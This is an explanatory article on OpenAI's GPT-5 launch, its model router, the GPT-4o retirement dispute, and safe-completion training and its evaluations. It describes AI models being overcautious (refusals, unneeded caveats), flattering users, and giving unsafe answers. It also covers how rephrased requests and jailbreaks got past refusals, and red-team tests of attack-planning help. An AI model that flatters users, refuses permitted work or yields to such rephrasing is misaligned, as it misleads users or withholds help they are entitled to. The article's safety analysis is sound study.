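# OpenAI's GPT-5 launch and safe-completion training

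## The August 2025 launch, the router and the retired models

OpenAI released GPT-5, a family of large language models, on 7 August 2025. It made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew five older models from the service at the same time. GPT-5 includes several models and a router that chooses which one answers each message, so users often did not know which model had replied. This routing explains a good part of the anger that followed the launch. It also affects how OpenAI's safety and accuracy figures apply to ChatGPT, because the company mostly tested the models individually, while users get whichever one the router picks.

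### The models and what OpenAI claimed for them

OpenAI names the individual models in a system card, the document in which it reports a model's safety tests at release. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), each new model has a predecessor:

| GPT-5 model | Successor to | Role |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Fast model that answers most questions |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Smaller fast model, for use after a user reaches the usage limit |
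| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Reasoning model for harder problems |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Smaller reasoning model, for use after the limit |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Smallest and fastest reasoning model, for developers |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra computation in parallel; "GPT-5 pro" in ChatGPT |

The main division is between gpt-5-main, which replies at once, and gpt-5-thinking, which can work through a long internal chain of thought before replying. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models use the API, where they choose the model themselves instead of having a router choose it.

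Models like these are trained in two phases. They are first pre-trained on a very large body of text, and post-training then turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure (often another model, called a reward model) rates them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. OpenAI's reasoning models learn to produce a chain of thought through reinforcement learning. Language models also do much of the grading after training. These models, called autograders, produced many of the results in the system card, so those results are only as reliable as the grading.

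OpenAI announced GPT-5 in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), claiming record results in mathematics, coding, health and image understanding. It also claimed that the model made fewer factual errors than its predecessors, was more open about tasks it could not complete, and flattered users less. OpenAI introduced a new form of safety training, safe-completions, which rewards the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. As a precaution, it placed gpt-5-thinking under its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm.

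### How the router chooses

Before August 2025, paying customers picked a model from a menu of names such as GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which meant very little to newcomers. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the router as the solution to that menu, according to Fortune (2025).

According to OpenAI, the router sends each message to gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals from real use, including when users switch models by hand, how often they prefer one response to another, and the measured correctness of answers.

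When users reach their usage limit, a mini version of each model handles their remaining questions. The Decoder reported that in the first days, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the ordinary paid plan, could send 100 messages every three hours before reaching that limit. They could also select GPT-5 Thinking manually for up to 200 messages a week. Messages that the router sent to the reasoning model did not count towards the 200, which gave people a reason to leave the choice to the router.

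The router can send an easy question to the reasoning model, which makes the user wait longer than necessary, or a hard question to the fast model, which gives a weaker answer. Nothing in the weaker answer shows that the router caused it, and the menu shows only one name, so users would naturally conclude that GPT-5 is worse than the model it replaced. Someone who had used o3 for difficult work and whose questions now went to gpt-5-main was using a less capable model than before. In OpenAI's own tests on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without web access, o3 54% and gpt-5-main 46%.

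For the headline benchmarks, OpenAI ran its models at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Users whose messages went to the fast model got instant replies, without the long reasoning behind the advertised scores.

### The backlash of August 2025

On 7 August, OpenAI removed five models from ChatGPT's menu: GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, and the more expensive plans also included the pro version. Of the five, GPT-4o had by far the most devoted following. It had been ChatGPT's default for longer than any other model apart from the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep it. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI jokingly asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and its admirers remembered this.

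The router failed on the same day. In an 8 August post, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025) on his blog, Altman said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised to adjust the decision boundary, the point at which the router treats a message as needing reasoning, and to make it clearer which model was answering. He also promised Plus subscribers double the usage limits and the option of keeping GPT-4o.

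The broken router could account for poor answers on the first day, but not for all of the discontent. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) also reported complaints about GPT-5's lack of personality, its short replies and how quickly people reached the usage limits, and repairing the router would fix none of these. Most of OpenAI's later changes had nothing to do with the fault, which also suggests that the router was only part of the problem.

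On 12 August OpenAI brought back the model menu. Its *ChatGPT release notes* list three settings for GPT-5: "Fast", "Thinking" and "Auto", which left the choice to the router. GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users, but not for free users, and a toggle restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 returned only for subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan, because it needed so much hardware. Five days after a launch that was supposed to remove the list of models, paying users had a longer list than on launch day. OpenAI also raised the weekly allowance for GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages for Plus users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that Altman conceded OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued certain traits of GPT-4o.

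Altman also said that a warmer GPT-5 was coming, one that most users would find "not as annoying" as GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*. OpenAI released it on 15 August, explaining that users had found the first version too reserved and professional. The new one would add small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and reported no increase in sycophancy on the internal tests it had used at launch. The distinction is a fine one, because a model that praises every question is flattering people even if the praise is brief. OpenAI itself called warmth without sycophancy an unsolved research problem.

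### Routing for safety, and the end of routing for difficulty

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Under the August design, a user's explicit choice had determined which model responded. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better.

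By the end of September the tests had begun, and GPT-4o users noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed them in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The system worked message by message, the change of model was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out was a much broader category than acute distress. Adults complained that OpenAI was treating them like children, according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*. The complaint was fair at least on disclosure, because people who paid for a particular model had little choice if they had to ask to learn that another had answered.

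On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, when users had addressed them to the router or to a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. It had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that day, the model now handled such questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The safety router had been introduced a month earlier to apply more reasoning to sensitive messages, but its main effect now was to move them to a newer model.

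The router's original function, automatic model selection, survived the move to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but on 11 December OpenAI switched it off for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They would now get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI said it wanted to maximise choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on reporting by Wired, linked it to a fall in daily use, since many people prefer a quick answer to a better one. Both cost and usage would have favoured the change, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

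The router had increased the use of reasoning models while it lasted. According to The Decoder, the share of users who used them rose from under 1% before GPT-5 to 7% after it among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If free users went back to their earlier usage after December, few of them would have benefited from any advantages gpt-5-thinking and its successors had over the fast models.

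Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months, though it became harder to find when OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu in March 2026. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide. Its notice that day said ChatGPT could "still switch automatically for safety purposes". So the only part of the router left on the consumer plans is the safety switching, which OpenAI added after the launch. At the launch, OpenAI had said it planned to merge fast answers and reasoning into a single model in the near future. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, can start an answer while it continues to think, but users still select a level of reasoning.

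### The dispute over GPT-4o and its final removal

GPT-4o's return in August 2025 was temporary, and Altman said at the time that OpenAI would watch how many people used it. Researchers have since studied the users who campaigned to keep the model, often under the label #keep4o.

Users objected to losing the model for both practical and personal reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the backlash and found expressions of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 of them, or 27%. Other posts were about work, from people who had spent months learning the model's quirks and building prompts and procedures around its output. One called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Only 93 posts, about 6%, combined dependence on the model for work with personal attachment, so these seem to have been largely separate complaints.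 Paying customers also thought they had a right to choose the tools they worked with.

The personal effects were clearest in communities where people treat a chatbot as a partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of one such Reddit forum, found that model updates and the loss of a companion made up 16.73% of the discussion. One member wrote of grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports similar reactions from a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English-speaking user who felt the loss of a companion, though other users only found the new model's performance uneven.

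These studies show that the attachment was real and sometimes intense, but not how common it was, because people who post about losing a model are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users. The studies also don't settle whether GPT-5 was worse at the tasks in question. A Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) complained about GPT-5's competence rather than its warmth, reporting that GPT-4o had given sharp criticism of their fiction, while GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story that it had not.

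Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, treats it as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. Grief fits some of the forum posts, but it is a poor fit for people whose workflows broke, since their loss needs no psychological explanation. Users also defend products because the products are good, so opposition to a model's retirement doesn't by itself show that emotional tuning caused it.

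OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations gave it firmer grounds for retiring GPT-4o. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the October version of GPT-5. They judged that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. The previous version of GPT-5 had also done poorly on OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance, where 50% of its answers met the company's standard, compared with 97% for the October version. The evidence therefore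 supports the removal of GPT-4o in 2026 much better than it supports the abrupt replacement of August 2025.

The announcement came on 29 January 2026. OpenAI (2026) argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had adopted what people liked about GPT-4o, with more warmth, better support for creative work and controls over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But most of ChatGPT's users could not have chosen it, because OpenAI had restored it to paying users only. ChatGPT also had more than 700 million weekly users by autumn 2025, and 0.1% of 700 million is about 700,000 people.

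OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, together with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 Instant and Thinking. Developers could still use the models through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* dates the end of GPT-4o's API access to that February. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 on 26 June and scheduled o3's removal for 26 August. Users of GPT-4o had about two weeks' warning, those of GPT-4.5 had 30 days and those of o3 had 90. By June 2026 OpenAI had stated a general rule that a model stays in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor appears, which is roughly what business users had asked for in August 2025.

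## How safe-completion training works

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used refusal training, which teaches a model to either comply fully with a request if it seems harmless or decline if it seems harmful. This works well enough when someone openly asks how to make a bomb, but much less well when the wording hides the purpose or the purpose is unclear. OpenAI developed safe-completions mainly for those cases.

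### The fault in refusal training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced the method, illustrates the problem with two requests to o3 about fireworks. Both were for the figures needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One was worded like an engineering course exercise, and o3 answered it in full, including recommended components. The other asked more bluntly how to light the charge, and o3 refused in one sentence. Excerpts from o3's reasoning show that it treated the first request as a technical calculation, but recalled the policy on weapons when given the second and concluded that it had to refuse.

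The two answers would have been equally useful to someone with bad intentions, so the refusal didn't protect anyone if the user was willing to rephrase. Refusal training also made it hard for OpenAI's policy writers to set rules in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge has good and bad uses. A rule strict enough to block every dangerous answer, such as a ban on virology questions, also blocks legitimate questions from students and researchers, while a looser rule lets some dangerous detail through.

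GPT-5 handled the engineering version differently, declining to give the figures and explaining why. It referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a blog post about the method, presents this as an advance on the choice between complying and refusing. The answer was safer than o3's but less useful to someone preparing a legitimate display. In its chain of thought, GPT-5 concluded that it should "refuse politely", and its answer was in effect a polite refusal. Safe-completion training can therefore make a model stricter as well as more forthcoming.

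### Teaching the model the policy

Safe-completion training builds on two earlier methods. For GPT-4, OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards, which break a safety policy into separate clauses and score answers against them, giving more detailed feedback than a single verdict. For its reasoning models o1 and o3, it used deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training a model on the text of the policy itself, so that it can recall the relevant passage and reason about it before answering. Older methods used the policy only to label training examples, and the model had to work out the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment let o3 reason about the rules directly, but o3 had learned to use them to decide whether to comply or refuse.

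Safe-completion training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In both stages, every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy. Each category has a written specification that defines safe and unsafe answers.

To produce examples for fine-tuning, OpenAI attaches the specification to the prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it before answering, and records the model's chain of thought and answer. Another reasoning model, which also has the specification, checks the answers, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI then removes the specification and trains the new model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the original prompt alone. Because the recorded reasoning refers to the specification, the new model has to learn the specification to reproduce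 that reasoning.

Up to this point the procedure is the same as in deliberative alignment. The change is in the instruction that accompanies the specification, which used to ask for a decision to comply or refuse and now offers three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it outright
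- a refusal with redirection, which gives a short reason and suggests alternatives, when the model cannot safely meet even part of the request.

In one training example, a user asks whether they can pay for chewing gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The chain of thought identifies this as a request for help with theft, which the policy forbids. The answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

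OpenAI applied safe-completions to both the reasoning and chat models in GPT-5, but Yuan and colleagues describe the training only for models that reason before they answer. They don't explain how OpenAI adapted the fine-tuning stage for gpt-5-main, which has no chain of thought in which to consult a policy.

### The reward and what it favours

Fine-tuning gives the model a first version of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning then refines it. Under refusal training, the reward depended on whether the model correctly refused. Safe-completion training instead uses two scores, both based on the prompt and the final answer but not the chain of thought.

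The safety score, s, runs from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can earn it in two ways. Direct helpfulness is the degree to which the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is the degree to which it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being in some other way, for example through relevant alternatives or a clear explanation of a refusal. A high score on either is enough. The reward, r, is the product of the two scores:

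r = h × s

The following table uses illustrative numbers, not OpenAI's, to show how the formula would rank four possible answers to a dual-use prompt. A dual-use prompt is a request with unclear intent whose answer could serve a good or a bad purpose.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, clearly unsafe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
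| Refusal with useful redirection | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full answer, borderline violation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first three rows show the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Dangerous answers and curt refusals both earn almost no reward, so the model does best by finding something useful that it can safely offer. Refusal training didn't encourage this, because it treated a bare refusal of a harmful request as a correct response.

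The last row conflicts with OpenAI's description of the method. Yuan and colleagues write that the training maximises helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", and the blog post calls the safety part of the reward a constraint. A strict constraint would rank any answer that broke the policy below every answer that kept to it, but the formula ranks the borderline answer first because its extra helpfulness outweighs its lower safety score. The product works like a prohibition only when s is close to zero.

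Under this formula, the incentive to break the policy is greatest when the best safe answer is least helpful. A full answer with h = 1 beats a perfectly safe answer whenever its safety score is higher than the safe answer's helpfulness score. To beat the redirection in the table, it needs a safety score above 0.6. If the best safe answer scored only 0.3 for helpfulness, a full answer with a safety score of 0.4 would win. Rewarding indirect helpfulness therefore also improves safety, because fewer violations can beat a redirection that gets a higher reward.

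This flaw may matter little in practice, because intermediate safety scores are meant for minor violations, and a reliable scorer would allow the trade only for those. But if the safety model mistakenly gives a serious violation 0.7 instead of 0, the formula can make that violation the highest-scoring answer available, whereas a rule requiring a perfect safety score would still reject it. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the safety model gives intermediate scores, so the size of the problem is unknown.

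### Stricter alternatives

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method from other researchers that the OpenAI paper cites, uses a stricter reward. It maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. For as long as the model exceeds that limit, a weight called a Lagrange multiplier increases the penalty for harm. In the product formula, by contrast, a given gain in helpfulness can always make up for a given loss of safety. Safe RLHF's limit applies to the average harm over many answers, so a single answer can still exceed it.

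*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to the same task under different intentions, also multiplies safety by helpfulness, but it uses a simpler safety score of either 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe). An unsafe answer therefore scores zero overall, however helpful it is. *SafeSearch* (2025), which covers training models that search the web, goes further and gives unsafe answers a negative score.

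These rules come closer to a strict constraint, but they don't account for severity. With a yes-or-no score, an answer with one detail too many scores as low as a complete set of instructions, so training doesn't steer the model toward the milder failure. The best argument for OpenAI's graded score is that it penalizes the milder failure less.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle both text and images, adds weighted scores instead of multiplying them. Its reward is the sum of safety, helpfulness and a small efficiency bonus, minus a penalty for refusing harmless requests. Safety is meant to take strict priority, but an unsafe answer still keeps its points for helpfulness, so safety always comes first only if its weight is greater than everything the other terms could contribute.

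None of these designs rewards safety alone. Doing so can push a model towards blanket refusals, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The report tested a reward based only on a safety classifier's verdict, with "controversial" answers treated as unsafe. To avoid blanket refusals, it also proposed a reward that combined safety with helpfulness and a low refusal rate.

### Meaningful facilitation, and why intent still counts

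OpenAI rewrote the policy on illicit behaviour behind the safety score for the new method. The old policy required the model to refuse a prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. The new threshold is meaningful facilitation, which means that the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The assessment covers step-by-step guidance, help with troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and the supply of ideas.

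For requests near the threshold, the policy allows a restricted answer. A user who asks which methods work best for car thieves, for example, can get a broad overview of commonly known techniques. The model would probably have refused under the old policy, because the question resembles a request for advice on theft.

OpenAI describes the method as centred on the output, but the user's intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline politely, even if they ask only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, applies the same rule to simple geometry. The model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks for it, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy. It also should not refuse and then give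 the volume anyway as a geometry problem. OpenAI reasons that helping after a user has declared an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose.

This brings back some of the weakness of refusal training, because a user can get the answer by leaving out their purpose, but the consequences are much smaller. In the fireworks example, rephrasing the request got the user detailed instructions from o3. Under the new policy, a user who hides their intent should get only what the policy allows for an ambiguous request. How well this works depends on how well OpenAI has chosen which information to permit.

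The *Model Spec* also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent when deciding whether to refuse. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* instead trains models to ask clarifying questions when a request seems risky. Its reward limits the efficiency bonus because that bonus discouraged such questions in earlier designs. Clarification can help an honest user whose request was vague, but a dishonest user can lie, which supports OpenAI's rule.

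### What became of the method

OpenAI soon began using the term "safe completion" more generally. In the February 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some requests require "refusal or extra caution". By the October edition, the phrase was "refusal or safe completion". Under that edition's rule for dual-use information, the model should give neutral facts but leave out detailed steps, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk. For instance, it can describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms but cannot give a recipe.

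However, the *Model Spec* is not evidence that OpenAI still uses the same reward. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour and deliberately leaves out the training recipe, which may change while the behaviour stays the same.

The system cards of later models give a little more detail. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that model to be as helpful as possible on dual-use cybersecurity topics, while refusing or de-escalating requests for operational help with certain forbidden actions, such as creating malware. OpenAI also took new steps to discourage unnecessary refusals and excessive caveats. It did not say what caused the caveats, but rewarding a model for explaining risks could well encourage them.

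Safe-completions also make it harder to measure what a model can do, because a partial answer may hide knowledge that the model has. In one biology test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when OpenAI counted only correct answers. When refusals and safe-completions also counted as successes, the score rose to 83.8%, above the experts' 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) states only, in its training section, that reasoning helps the models follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies.

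Researchers outside OpenAI have adopted parts of the method. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) uses safe-completions for requests about self-harm, where a flat refusal could do damage, and finds that a small set of examples is enough to teach a model to respond this way. It used 524 self-harm prompts, 357 of them worded to get around a model's safety training.

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) get a model to offer constructive alternatives without safe-completion training. They change the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, while it is producing an answer. They first find a "refusal" direction by comparing activations for harmful prompts the model refuses with activations for harmful prompts it answers. They then find an "alternative" direction by comparing refusals that include an explanation and a suggestion with refusals that include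 neither, and remove its overlap with the refusal direction.

For each new prompt, ALTSTEER measures how closely the model's activations match the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. If the average is positive, it intervenes. The push towards refusal is strongest at the start of the answer and then fades, while the push towards alternatives grows. In tests on the openly available Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 model families, this produced more constructive answers to harmful requests and preserved performance on harmless ones.

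ALTSTEER improves the wording of refusals but keeps the model's existing boundary between refusing and complying. It determines whether to intervene before the answer begins, based on how inclined the model already is to refuse. If a model treated a dual-use prompt as a harmless technical exercise, as o3 did with the fireworks request, ALTSTEER would probably not intervene. OpenAI's method scores the answer, so it can penalise dangerous detail even when the prompt seems harmless.

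The middle option, a high-level answer, may be less safe than OpenAI assumes in its policy. Uppaal and colleagues sorted 20 models' responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. High-level answers on the requested topic were often unsafe, because even a general account can reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Concrete answers to a safer version of the task were unsafe much less often. Another language model graded the answers for how harmful they were, not for whether they broke OpenAI's policy, so OpenAI might allow some of the answers marked unsafe. The finding is still a reason to prefer helping with a safer task over giving a high-level answer to the original one. OpenAI's reward can encourage either, depending on how the two reward models score them.

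## Whether safe-completions made answers safer

Safe-completion training appears to have made GPT-5's answers safer on requests that could help someone commit a crime or build a weapon, at least compared with o3. GPT-5's early record with users at risk of harming themselves was worse, and the best-known outside test in that area compared it with GPT-4o. Many findings that seem to contradict each other come from tests that used different older models as baselines or covered different kinds of harm.

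### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pre-training data and post-training recipe, similar to o4-mini's. They differed only in safety training, which taught one to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. The production pair was o3 and gpt-5-thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The controlled pair is therefore the better test of the method, but the production pair is closer to what users experienced.

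The test prompts were about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related messages from ChatGPT users. Two thirds concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest concerned hate, sensitive information and erotic content. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then classified the intent of each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, assessed whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It erred on the side of caution when classifying intent, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

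In the production pair, gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts but stayed about the same on malicious ones. So most of the 10-point gain on malicious prompts probably came from other differences between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe-completion training works especially well in stronger models. That is possible, but too much else changed between o3 and gpt-5-thinking for this comparison to show it.

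In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. This is predictable, because a model that tries to offer something useful instead of simply refusing can reveal too much. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably mild. They had another grader, which was not given the policy, rate the unsafe answers by the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. In both pairs of models, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful on average.

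The difference was clearest in a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of gpt-5-thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Since gpt-5-thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, the overall drop in moderate- or high-risk answers was larger than these percentages suggest. In the controlled pair, however, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. For biology, then, the controlled experiment supports the claim that the method makes answers more helpful without making them less safe, but not the claim that it makes unsafe answers rarer.

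### What the helpfulness scores measure

On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1, an answer that gives no direct help but explains the risks scores 2, a partial answer or useful alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4. The controlled safe-completion model improved most on malicious prompts, where it gained more than a point, but a model can gain a point just by adding safety information to its refusals. On benign and dual-use prompts, where users are more likely to have a legitimate need, the gains were statistically significant but small.

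OpenAI also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two models' averages can cover different prompts. If o3 answers a hard prompt dangerously, that answer is left out of its average, while a cautious answer from gpt-5-thinking to the same prompt counts and may lower its average. This may have worked against gpt-5-thinking, and it makes the size of the difference in helpfulness hard to interpret.

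Human ratings avoid some of these problems. Yuan and colleagues had outside reviewers judge pairs of answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair. The reviewers did not know which model had written which answer, and they used their own idea of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe-completion | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
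|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety score (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The reviewers did not use the scale that penalises refusals but still found the safe-completion answers more helpful, so the scale alone cannot explain that advantage. They also preferred how these answers balanced helping with avoiding harm. The safety gain in the controlled pair was much smaller, though the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third. OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on knowledge-work tasks, not for expertise in weapons or crime, so they may have missed some dangerous technical details.

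### Red teams and the fast model

Ordinary ChatGPT messages show how a model usually behaves, but not how it responds to people seeking dangerous help. To test that, companies use red teams, testers who deliberately try to make a model do harm. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to try to get the models' help in planning violent attacks. They talked to o3 and gpt-5-thinking side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 65.1% of comparisons. OpenAI attributed the result to the amount of detail in the answers and to safe-completion training. This is a clear advantage over o3, but the safer of two answers can still be dangerous.

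Microsoft's red team also compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, using more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations. It found gpt-5-thinking safer on dangerous capabilities, such as writing malware, and on harmful content, such as sexual or violent material. It was less satisfied with how the model recognised and responded to some people in mental or emotional distress. Security researchers outside OpenAI and Microsoft found ways past GPT-5's safeguards soon after its release, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

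These results concern the reasoning model, but most ChatGPT messages went to gpt-5-main. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o on difficult conversations based on real use. gpt-5-main did significantly better on violent and non-violent illicit behaviour, an improvement OpenAI credited to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

OpenAI pointed out that o4-mini scored about as badly on threatening hate, but this is a weak defence because gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, not o4-mini. OpenAI also said its researchers had reviewed the sexual exploitation answers and found the violations minor. It attributed smaller declines in three other categories, including sexual content involving minors, to noise. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepted the same explanation for a small decline by gpt-5-thinking on personal data, but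 said it would have been better for OpenAI to run the test again.

The mixed results make sense given how the method works. A safe-completion can often make an answer about lock-picking or chemistry safe by leaving out the practical details. Leaving out details helps much less with a threatening message or an exploitative story, where the content itself is harmful.

The fast model, gpt-5-main, was also easier to manipulate. OpenAI combined forbidden requests with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Depending on the type of request, gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers 99.5 to 99.9% of the time, and gpt-5-main 93.4 to 97.8%. GPT-4o's results were close to gpt-5-main's. The safety of ChatGPT's answers therefore depended partly on which model the router chose.

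### Poisons and biological weapons in real use

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had answered questions about making poisons and biological weapons. The Journal said "hundreds" of users had asked such questions in the summer of 2025 (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Scientists and defence experts later checked how accurate and helpful the answers were.

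*챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the report, says that some of the answers were detailed enough for someone with high-school knowledge to follow. It says the queries came after an upgrade to ChatGPT in summer 2025. GPT-5 wasn't released until 7 August, and ChatGPT had other updates that summer, so the timing isn't enough to attribute the answers to GPT-5. The number of users also isn't a failure rate. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 or GPT-4o would require knowing how many similar questions each model received and how many it handled safely.

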